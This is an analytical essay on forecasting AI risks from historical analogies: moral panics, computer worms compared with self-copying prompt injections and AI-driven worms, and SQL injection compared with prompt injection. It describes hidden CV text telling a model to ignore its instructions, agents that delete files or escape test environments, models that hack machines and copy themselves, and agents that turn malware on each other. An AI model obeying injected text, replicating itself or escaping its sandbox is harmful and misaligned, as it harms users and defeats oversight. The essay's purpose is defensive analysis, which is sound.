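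In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Today, as Orben remarks, many parents would be delighted if their children listened to radio dramas. Eighteenth-century critics worried that novels caused a "reading mania", and philosophers in ancient Greece worried about writing.

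If alarm follows almost any popular technology, then alarm is only weak evidence that a particular one is dangerous. Suppose 90% of harmful technologies and 80% of harmless ones cause public alarm. Someone who thought a new technology had a 10% chance of being harmful should raise that estimate to only about 11% on learning that the public is alarmed.

I think this version is sound as far as it goes.

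Orben's history of old fears about technology gives people a reason to ignore how loud the alarm about AI is, but no reason to think that AI is safe. It would be evidence of safety only if alarm were more common around harmless technologies than harmful ones, and nobody cited here has shown this. It also doesn't address any specific argument about how AI could cause harm. Orben complains that research keeps starting over and arriving too late to help, but she doesn't claim that all the old fears were baseless. Her cases mostly concern children's leisure, which is very different from weapons or industrial accidents.

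Some past fears were also right. Public health scientists warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, and it went on to poison children for decades. Even the fear of coffee, a favourite example of a silly one, had some basis. Rulers disliked coffee houses because they thought rebels would meet there, and some rebels did. People tend to leave fears that proved right off lists of panics because "panic" means an exaggerated fear. A fair count would need a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out, along with harms, such as those of tobacco, that too few people feared early on.

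Other harms stayed small because people feared them and acted. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Scientists later measured the damage, governments agreed in 1987 to limit the gases, and the layer has begun to recover. Without those measurements, it would be easier to mistake the warning for a false alarm. The millennium bug is harder to judge, because programmers repaired a great many systems before 2000, but countries that did much less also had few serious failures.

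The record also can't contain a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it down. A civilisation will therefore find no extinctions in its past whether it was safe or lucky. This makes a clean record less reassuring, but it isn't evidence of danger, and it doesn't apply to disasters that would have left survivors. Even without this problem, the record rules out less than people might expect. With the counting method that gives Freitas-Groff the longest record, a clean record would have been less than 1% likely only if each threatening invention carried an extinction risk above about 5.5%. With the method that gives the shortest record, the risk would have to be above 48.7%.

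### Looking for the cause

Another, simpler fault in the panic argument is that Orben's cycle explains why people become alarmed about a technology, but nothing in the cycle makes the technology harmless. Philosophers who study analogy have come to regard a missing connection like this as a more serious problem than having few similarities.

An analogy can get weaker with an added similarity or stronger with an added difference. Bartha's entry on analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but the comparison gives better support for life on ancient Mars because cold makes life harder.

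Besides causal connections within the source, Hesse required that the two cases in a good scientific analogy share observable properties, and that the target not be known to lack any of the source's essential properties or causes. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid. Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow. Bartha thinks her conditions point in the right direction but are too strict. They would exclude every analogy in mathematics, and they treat some differences as essential regardless of what the analogy is for.

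His own test requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the outcome, and reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. English law illustrates this. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The manufacturer owed her reasonable care, partly because she had no chance to inspect the drink. A court later extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, since he could examine the crane and knew about its defects. The crane was much more like the lift than the ginger beer was, but the decisions depended on whether the victim could have checked for the defect.

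The same test applies when someone compares AI with a more capable species. Humans drove other animals to extinction by hunting them and taking their land, not simply by being clever. So the comparison depends on whether AI systems would pursue goals that conflict with what people need and whether they could achieve them, and much less on whether a computer resembles a brain.

Passing the test doesn't give a forecaster a probability. Bartha distinguishes analogies that make a conclusion more probable from those that only show it deserves investigation, and warns that converting one into the other is hard. Nobody has found an acceptable general rule for how much support an analogy provides.

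### Questions to ask before accepting a history

These ideas lead to some practical questions for a forecaster who, for example, wants to use the history of radio to judge today's worries about children and AI chatbots.

1. What outcome is the forecaster carrying over? "Radio turned out fine" could mean that the alarm faded or that children came to no harm. Orben's history is about the alarm.
2. What caused that outcome? Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940, and parents complained that they couldn't keep the device out of the home. The worry later moved to television. This explains why alarm rose and fell, but not whether radio harmed anyone.
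3. Is the same cause present now? Chatbots have also spread quickly and reached children at home, so a similar wave of alarm is a reasonable forecast. For the claim that children will be unharmed, the forecaster hasn't yet named a cause to look for.
4. Does any difference remove the cause, or add one that works the other way? A radio station sent the same programme to every home, while a chatbot answers each child individually. That could make dependence more likely. It gives no reason to expect less alarm.
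5. What history would an opponent choose? Someone more worried might pick tobacco, which was popular for decades before most people accepted that it was deadly. The forecaster should be able to explain why radio is the better match.
6. Did the forecaster know how the story ended before choosing it? In this case, certainly. People bring up the radio scare because it now looks foolish.

Given these answers, the history of radio is a fairly good guide to how parents, politicians and researchers will react to chatbots, but a poor guide to how chatbots will affect children.

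## Checking whether the conditions for the old threats are present: computer worms

Computer worms allow a stricter check than radio does, because engineers worked out in detail which conditions caused the old outbreaks. A forecaster can look for each of those conditions among AI agents.

A worm can spread without human help, unlike a virus in the strict sense, which attaches itself to a file and usually spreads only when a person opens that file or passes it on.

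### What the two outbreaks needed

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first worm to spread widely on the internet. It guessed passwords, used flaws in two common network programs, and entered machines that let in users from certain other machines without a password. It could run on only two families of computer, but universities and laboratories owned many of both. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 machines then online, though that figure began as a guess. Morris had programmed the worm to check for an existing copy of itself, but to install another one anyway one time in seven. This was so often that copies piled up until many machines could do little except run them.

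SQL Slammer, released on 25 January 2003, was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. It spread through a single flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier. David Moore and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines, and it reached at least 75,000 in all. It did nothing to the data on them, but the flood of copies stopped cash machines and delayed flights. Healey's bank cut itself off from the internet for a week.

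The two worms had four conditions in common:

- **Trust between machines.** A computer acted on what another one sent without checking whether it should. In 1988 this was partly a deliberate convenience. In 2003 the database software processed a message from any stranger.
- **Exposed services.** Programs on each machine were waiting for connections from outside.
- **Identical flaws.** One method of entry worked on thousands of machines.
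- **Many connected hosts.** Each infected machine could reach plenty of others.

These conditions describe only the network. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) adds that somebody must be able and willing to release a worm. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks.

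However, Morris's worm and Slammer had many things in common, and a list drawn only from outbreaks can't show which of those things were necessary. To find out, a forecaster also needs a case where people expected worms and none came.

### The phone worms that never came

In June 2004, security companies received a worm called Cabir, which spread between mobile phones over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. It was weak because the owner of the receiving phone had to accept the file and agree to install it. A year later, a worm called Commwarrior also spread through picture messages, which could travel any distance. Phones were becoming small, always-connected computers, and many security researchers expected phone worms to follow the same history as PC worms.

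The best-argued version came from Wang, González and colleagues in *Understanding the Spreading Patterns of Mobile Phone Viruses* (2009). They used the records of 6.2 million phone customers to simulate how an infection would spread. A Bluetooth worm could eventually reach every vulnerable phone, but only as fast as people came near each other. A worm sent by picture message could spread within hours if enough phones ran the same operating system. Too few did in 2009, so the phones it could infect were split into small, separate groups. The researchers thought this explained why no major outbreak had happened, and predicted a serious threat once one system became common enough.

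By 2014 Android ran on about four in five new smartphones, and no mass worm had appeared. The researchers had correctly identified one missing condition, but meeting it made no difference because another was missing too. Ordinary phones ran few services that strangers could connect to. Their operating systems isolated apps from one another, and most new software came through Apple's or Google's app store. Mobile operators could also filter picture messages centrally. Criminals wrote many malicious phone apps, but those spread by tricking people into installing them, so they could not spread the way Slammer did.

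A small exception supports this explanation. In November 2009 a worm called Ikee spread among iPhones in Australia and changed their wallpaper. It infected only phones whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions, installed a remote login service and left its standard password unchanged. Those owners had restored the conditions for a worm, an exposed service and the same flaw on every phone.

In 2015 the researcher Joshua Drake announced a more serious exception, a group of flaws called Stagefright that might let a picture message take over an Android phone before its owner opened the message. As many as 950 million phones had the flaws, but no worm followed. Protections in Android made the flaws hard to exploit reliably, and Google and some operators stopped phones from processing such messages automatically.

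Technical barriers may not have been the whole reason, either. Spyware companies have since found ways into phones that need no action by the owner, and Halstead and Righetti discuss one of them, FORCEDENTRY, as a possible basis for a worm. Whoever holds such a tool usually earns more by using it quietly on a few targets than by starting an outbreak that gets the flaw fixed.

### The same conditions among AI agents

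People use "AI worm" for two different things, and the conditions are different for each. A self-copying injection is a piece of text. An agent reads it, obeys it and puts a copy into something it sends or saves, where another agent may read it in turn. An AI-driven worm is malicious software that uses a language model to work out how to break into each computer it finds, and the victims need not use AI at all. In late 2026 the check comes out roughly like this:

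| Condition | Self-copying injections | AI-driven worms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust between machines | Present: agents can obey text from strangers | Depends on how well a network separates its machines |
| Exposed services | Present in agents that read outside mail or files | Common on cheap home devices, rarer on well-run company networks |
| Identical flaws | Present: many agents run on a few models | Much less necessary |
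| Many connected hosts | Uncertain | Present, though few machines can run a capable model alone |

Agents are much more exposed than phones were, because an assistant that ignores mail from strangers can't do much of its job, while a phone that blocks files from strangers is still useful.

In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi gave the first research demonstration of a self-copying injection, which they named Morris II. They showed that a message could make an AI email assistant misuse its owner's data and pass the message on. They tested it on assistants they had set up themselves. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists Morris II as an exercise.

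OpenAI found the same behaviour in its own models in June 2026 and published the result on 25 September. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that an automated attacker called GPT-Red discovered injections that made an agent carry out a harmful task and also reproduce the injection in emails, files, code comments or workplace chat. In one simulated case, the agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the injection. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. Its published examples show only one agent making a copy, so they don't establish that the injection would keep spreading from agent to agent.

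Whether the outbreak continues depends on how many others each compromised agent compromises. Suppose a compromised agent sends 50 messages before somebody notices, one recipient in 20 has an agent that can send mail unsupervised, and the injection works on one in five of those agents. Each compromised agent then compromises 50 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.5 others, and the outbreak dies out. If one recipient in five has such an agent, the figure rises to 2, and the outbreak grows. These numbers are invented, but they show why the "uncertain" in the table matters so much. As with phones in 2009, a threat can look absent while its hosts are scarce and then grow quickly once their share passes a threshold.

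The success rate can fall as well. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks and says this cut failures sixfold on its hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections. A similar cut would reduce the 2 in the example above to 0.33. Agents that run on the same model share its flaws, so one repair can protect them all, much as phone operators could protect millions of customers at once. No company can repair the copies of a freely downloadable model that run on other people's machines.

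AI-driven worms use such copies. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a prototype worm around a downloadable model small enough to run on one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI. They released the worm on an isolated network of 33 servers, office computers and smart devices, after giving each machine common real-world flaws. Over 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. When it took over a machine with a suitable processor, it installed another copy of the model there, which then did the reasoning for copies of the worm on weaker devices.

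This prototype does not need one of the old conditions, that many machines share the same flaw. Each earlier worm carried a fixed set of methods for breaking in, so fixing the flaws they relied on stopped it. The prototype could try something else when an attempt failed, and it used public advisories to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended. A forecaster who checked the 1988 list and found that today's machines no longer all have the same flaw would therefore be wrongly reassured.

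The experiment is weaker evidence about the remaining conditions, because the researchers had supplied them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the network was deliberately vulnerable and the worm made no attempt to hide. Ordinary measures, such as dividing a network into separate parts and cancelling stolen login details, still cut off its routes. The prototype also spread slowly, from one machine to about 21 in a week. At that rate it doubled roughly every day and a half, which gives defenders time to respond that they did not have with Slammer.

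Critics raised similar objections to an experiment by the safety group Palisade Research in May. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), models had to break into test machines and set up a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, copied itself in 33% of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, copying a Qwen model rather than itself, succeeded in 81%, while the older Opus 4 succeeded in only 6%. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared many such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that a company with even moderate monitoring would be a harder target. Another expert argued in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that the strongest models are too big to copy unnoticed, because moving hundreds of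 gigabytes across a monitored network would attract attention.

Size is a good objection for the largest models but a weaker one for small models on unmonitored devices. In research for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026), *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, warned on 12 October that small models might be months away from copying themselves onto such devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes the main tests. In one, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they could run it slowly. In another, the researchers placed a worm on one of eight simulated devices and instructed it to spread to the others.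 Of the freely downloadable models, only the larger GLM-5.2 could complete every step, and it reached all eight devices in four of five trials.

Small models could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect these models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. This forecast is about what the models can do and isn't by itself a forecast of a worm outbreak.

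Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software had started the worm, that they had told it to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The last objection is the most relevant to whether the old conditions are present. Because the targets required no login, the test shows whether a model can install itself once it has access, but not how many real TV boxes it could get into. If it could get into many, it could spread widely despite being slow. At one doubling every three days, which fits Zhou and Freeman's "doubling time of days", one infected device would become a million in about two months, and there would be no central way to turn them off.

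AI agents might release a worm even if no person wanted them to. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports an Anthropic experiment with three copies of the same Claude model. Each was told to rewrite a shared program in a different programming language, and they ended up using self-replicating malware against each other.

As far as the public record shows, neither a self-copying injection nor an AI-driven worm had caused an outbreak outside a laboratory by early December 2026, but two events came close. In July 2026, Cross reports, agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their test environment and spent about four and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was not a worm outbreak. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public code library that many programmers'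 tools install from automatically. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 affected packages. No language model directed the worm, but it shows that worms can still spread widely through trust between machines.

### Healey's forecast

Healey's July 2026 forecast doesn't require any of these new worms. He says some attacks depend mostly on vulnerability, meaning flaws so widespread that attackers hardly care whom they hit. Others depend mostly on deception, as when a spy stays hidden for months in one well-defended network. He argues that vulnerability caused most of the trouble from 1999 to 2004, and he expects AI to make it clearly dominant again.

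Besides Microsoft's security overhaul, Healey gives two reasons why the first period ended. Companies built up layers of defence, and from the mid-2000s professional criminals and intelligence agencies carried out more intrusions that relied on stealth. The many flaws that AI finds mainly threaten the gains from the overhaul. About a decade ago a system called Mayhem found nearly 14,000 flaws in a version of the Linux operating system, of which 250 were new and urgent, but it needed a specialist team and a supercomputer. Healey thinks that today's models have given everyone that ability. He cites an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview turned known flaws into eight different working attacks for well under $20,000.

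Healey is in effect predicting that one of the old conditions, a large number of shared flaws, will return. He also expects exposed machines to remain plentiful, since the defences that large companies can buy mostly don't protect home routers, baby monitors, hospital equipment and industrial controls.

Healey acknowledges that reducing cybersecurity to two factors is "always an oversimplification", and that AI may turn out to matter more by speeding up recovery or helping defenders work together. He says deception will remain the key to long-term spying. AI could eventually protect most systems, though he calls that future speculative. Deception may also become more important again once the old flaws have been found and fixed. The forecast is hard to score because Healey doesn't say when vulnerability will dominate or how to measure it.

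The counts for 2026 so far support his view. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. If attackers had been able to exploit only a fixed number, the share would have fallen by about half.

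Attackers have also had little time to use flaws recorded in October and November, so the 2026 share may still rise. But a count treats a flaw used once against an obscure program the same as one that exposed half the world's servers to attack, so it doesn't show whether damage doubled.

The count also leaves out attacks that rely on deception, so it can't show that vulnerability has become the dominant factor, since both kinds of attack could be growing. Healey himself quotes a report that AI-written phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening files, have begun to outperform those written by human experts.

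For worms, the type of software flaw matters more than the number of flaws. Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle to a major data-destroying worm is getting what they call an elite exploit, a way into widely used software that needs no action by the user and gives the attacker a high level of control. A leak in 2017 was close to a natural experiment. That April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published such exploits, which the US National Security Agency had developed. Everything else a major worm needed was evidently already in place, because within two months other attackers had used the exploits in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, which Halstead and Righetti estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively.

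With the Forecasting Research Institute, Halstead and Righetti asked experts and superforecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months, assuming anyone could download the models and use them without restriction. Under this scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so this is a rough guide at best. The estimate also concerns fast worms that rely on a single elite exploit. The June prototype used many ordinary flaws instead, and a worm like that could spread without an elite exploit, though more slowly.

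The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates too late because of Claude Mythos, which was much better than earlier models at turning flaws into working attacks. When they wrote, they did not think the condition had been met, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. They could not rule out that a freely downloadable model of the same ability would meet it.

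## Checking whether the old remedy exists: SQL injection and prompt injection

The blogger who placed AI agents at the DOS stage expects the old remedies to return along with the old threats. Many people who compare prompt injection with SQL injection expect the same. SQL injection is an attack on databases that troubled websites for more than a decade and now rarely affects them. If prompt injection follows the same course, it will cause serious trouble for some years and then be reliably fixed.

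### SQL injection and its cure

SQL is the language in which most programs put questions to a database. When someone logs in to a carelessly written website, the site pastes whatever the person typed into a line of SQL:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = 'pw123'`

An attacker who types `admin' -- ` into the name box, and nothing into the password box, turns the line into this:

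`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'admin' -- ' AND password = ''`

The attacker's quotation mark ends the name early, and SQL treats everything after the two dashes as a comment. The database therefore returns the administrator's record without checking the password.

One response is to clean the input, for example by "escaping" each quotation mark so that the database reads it as part of the name. *SeQLean* (2026) points out that escaping does nothing for numbers, which have no quotation marks around them. If a query ends in `WHERE id = 5`, an attacker can type `5 OR 1=1` and receive every record. Filters that look for known attacks also do badly. In *Security Mindset* (2022), a security worker who writes as elspood recalls testing one organisation every year and finding the same cross-site scripting flaw, which is related to SQL injection, in the same web form. The organisation's staff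 kept writing more complicated filters against the latest attack and never fixed the cause.

The remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a query with placeholders, such as `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?`, and the database works out the query's structure before it receives the values, so nothing in a value can become a command. If an attacker enters SQL as a name, the database looks for a user with that name and finds none. *SeQLean* uses the proof language Lean to show, for one query of this kind, that a parameter can narrow the answer but never widen it, whatever the database contains.

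The programmer doesn't have to recognise an attack, so attackers gain nothing by rewording it. The safe query also does everything the unsafe one did, with almost no extra work.

### The centre's reversal

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published two blog posts on language models on 30 August 2023, and neither contains the phrase "SQL injection of the future". The centre is nonetheless reputed to have predicted that year that prompt injection would follow the same course as SQL injection, and to have changed its mind later. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* put the prediction in its headline, and Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) also attributed it to the centre.

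In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, David C described SQL injection as a problem that engineers understood and seldom saw any more, and added that prompt injection might be inherent to language models. In *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, Martin R wrote that no failsafe measure existed and suggested putting fixed rules around the model. (The centre withholds most staff surnames, as The Record explains.)

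The centre doubted from the start that prompt injection would get a fix like the one for SQL injection. The comparison caught on anyway, and in December 2025 David C criticised it directly in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He had noticed that many experienced web security people assumed the two problems were alike. He called the comparison "dangerous" because SQL injection has a proper fix and prompt injection may never have one. An engineer who expects a fix might connect a model to a payment system now and plan to secure it later. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly says that the analogy helps to describe an attack but is "a poor guide to mitigation".

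David C still uses the history of SQL injection to forecast the threat from prompt injection, but not the remedy. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. His post ends by warning that a similar wave of breaches may follow if developers build generative AI into most applications without allowing for prompt injection.

### Why a language model has no such boundary

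His example is a recruiter's system that gives a model each candidate's CV and tells it to score whether the CV meets the requirements. One candidate adds hidden text, such as white letters on a white page, telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. A human reader wouldn't see the text, but the model may follow it.

A database handles a command and a stored name in different ways, while a language model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence and only predicts the next token, or small piece of text. Whether a sentence works as an instruction depends on how the model has learned to continue similar text. Developers can make attacks harder by putting tags around the CV and training the model to ignore orders inside them, but the model may not learn to do this reliably. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation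 of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which neither prompting nor further training reliably produced a usable separation between instructions and data.

SQL also has a strict grammar, so a database can identify exactly where a name begins and ends. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from information. A database also never has to follow instructions in a customer's surname, whereas some tasks given to an AI assistant require a stranger's words to cause an action. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar.

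David C would rather treat the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone without authority tricks into misusing its own. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks language models are "inherently confusable", so developers can only reduce the likelihood of a successful attack and the damage it does. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may, in his view, be a bad use for a language model.

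*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares prompt injection with a different old flaw, the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into memory than it has reserved space for, and the excess can overwrite data that controls the program. No single measure solved this. Engineers marked some memory as non-executable, shuffled the memory layout to make attacks harder, and eventually developed programming languages that prevent the error. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, cite figures showing that memory errors still account for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities.

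Buffer overflows are a better precedent for language models than SQL injection, and they would lead a forecaster to expect decades of partial protection rather than a cure. Even that forecast may be too hopeful, because a processor can enforce a rule that certain memory holds only data, while the equivalent for a language model is still a proposal.

### Signs of the predicted wave

By mid-2026, there was more evidence that attackers were interested in prompt injection than when Second Thoughts found almost no real attacks on agents. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites the security firm Check Point, whose detections of hidden instructions rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of the prompts it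 observed. Better detectors could explain some of that rise, and the figure counts attempts rather than breaches.

Researchers also keep finding openings. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all through the same flaw. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June. None of these sources counts completed breaches, so the wave of breaches is still a forecast, but the conditions David C described for 2010, wide adoption and little protection, do seem to be coming back.

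SQL injection itself can also return. Some companies let customers question a database in plain English, and a language model turns each question into SQL. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes how an outsider with no access to the database can get such a chatbot to write a harmful query by asking for things it should refuse. Parameterised queries don't help if the model writes the whole query, because the attacker can then influence the query's structure. The programmer can restore the protection by letting the model fill only the gaps in a fixed query and by limiting what the chatbot's account can read.

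When models write ordinary programs, the effect is the opposite. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) compared model and human answers to common programming tasks. It found that models almost always used parameterised queries, while a substantial share of the human answers pasted the user's input straight into the SQL.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Even if developers can't stop a model from being fooled, they can restrict what it can do afterwards. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent under the rule that, once it has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

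| Pattern | What the design enforces | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, since text in the results never reaches the model |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change what an email says, but not add a new action |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns only, say, yes or no | Get its own document wrongly sorted |
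| Dual model | One model plans without reading untrusted text, and another reads it but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the reading model hands over |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the data | Change what an email says |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database search, but not the reply |

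The dual model works much like a parameterised query. The planning model never sees the untrusted text and refers to it only by a label. Ordinary software inserts the text when it carries out the plan, too late for the text to change which actions the plan contains. Debenedetti and colleagues took this idea furthest in 2025 with a system called CaMeL, which uses the code-then-execute pattern. So the old remedy exists for AI agents, but only in the software around the model, and only for tasks that the model can plan without reading the untrusted text.

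Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the map-reduce or dual-model pattern for screening CVs. If a separate copy of the model reads each CV and returns only a score, hidden text in one CV cannot lower a rival's score or email the other applications to a stranger. It can still raise its own candidate's score, which was the candidate's only aim in David C's example.

The alternative is to make the model, or a filter in front of it, better at refusing. Narisetty and colleagues review the results of this approach. Most of twelve published defences had reported almost no successful attacks, but when Nasr and colleagues designed attacks against each one, those attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.5, one of its older models, found that attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If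 every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others.

Design-level defences have done better so far, though they have faced fewer attacks of that kind. On AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL stopped every injection of the type it was built to stop. It completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as much text.

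In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested another system, Progent, which checks each of an agent's attempted actions against a set of rules. They ran it three times with a small, freely downloadable model on three kinds of AgentDojo task. The table gives percentages without and with Progent, all during attacks.

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 → 1.9 | 31.9 → 31.9 |
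| Workplace chat | 58.3 → 10.8 | 47.5 → 20.8 |
| Email and calendar | 0.0 → 0.0 | 56.3 → 28.5 |
| Average | 25.8 → 4.2 | 45.2 → 27.1 |

On the banking tasks, Progent stopped nine-tenths of the attacks that had succeeded without it, without reducing the number of tasks completed. On the email and calendar tasks, it halved the number completed. It prevented no attacks there, because the small model ignored every injection even without Progent. Narisetty and colleagues then wrote an attack to deceive the language model that updates Progent's rules, and it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They admit that the attack may have been weak. They used only eight user tasks of each kind, and their company, LaunchSafe, builds its own security tools on the same principle.

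Other results from 2026 also show that making agents safer makes them less useful. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on more realistic tasks that change as the agent works. Most of the defences built on OpenAI's GPT-4o let very few attacks succeed, but largely because they blocked too much. With the most useful defence, the agent completed 53.4% of tasks, down from about 80% on AgentDojo. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports no successful attacks on its constrained agents, even when attackers adapted to the defence. That result assumes each task has a perfect policy setting out exactly what the agent may do. Producing such policies for everything people ask of an assistant may be the hardest part.

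### The argument from defaults

Some security people are more hopeful than David C, because earlier improvements didn't depend on everyone becoming careful. After about a decade of trying to fix software flaws, elspood looked for ways to eliminate whole classes of them. Only about 80% of the classes found in web applications had scalable solutions, but most of these solutions made it impossible for developers to introduce the flaw. Buffer overflows, for example, disappeared from web applications once developers no longer had direct access to memory. David C himself credits "better defaults" with the decline of SQL injection. Pete Luban of the security firm AttackIQ says in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* that developers can learn from the defence against SQL injection even if they can't copy the fix.

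Companies that sell tools for building agents could follow this example by turning on one of the six patterns unless the customer turns it off. But a default lasts only if people have little reason to change it. Programmers gave up nothing by switching to parameterised queries, while the agents in the Progent test completed 40% fewer tasks. Safe defaults will probably come first in narrow, repetitive work, where a developer can list the permitted actions in advance. They will be harder to establish for general-purpose assistants. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such assistants are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they run on current kinds of language model.

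### From fooled AI to AI with the wrong goals

Some writers extend the security comparison to AI that pursues the wrong goals without anyone attacking it, which alignment research aims to prevent. elspood argues that decades of securing software have shown that a system is robust against a kind of failure only if someone designed it to be, and that a list of known bad behaviours always lags behind new ones. The software industry needed a great many examples of cross-site scripting before it understood the proper fix. elspood doubts that alignment researchers will get so many chances, since the first serious failure could be fatal.

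Williams-King and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at how companies make models safe. Developers train a model to predict text, then train it to refuse harmful requests, and then patch each new trick that gets around the refusals. One simple phrase telling a model to disregard its instructions worked on OpenAI's models for 22 months. In their view, developers will keep losing this familiar race between attackers and defenders until they build safety in from the start. They want mathematical guarantees for systems whose failure would be catastrophic, though they concede that human intentions are hard to express mathematically.

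Most of their evidence concerns people attacking models, but Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that training an AI to have good values is unlike security because nobody is searching for the flaws. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who tries about 460 times has a 99% chance of getting past it at least once, even without learning from failure, and real attackers do learn. But the training process doesn't change to defeat the method used to give an AI good values, so Pope regards a method that works 99% of the time as very close to a solution.

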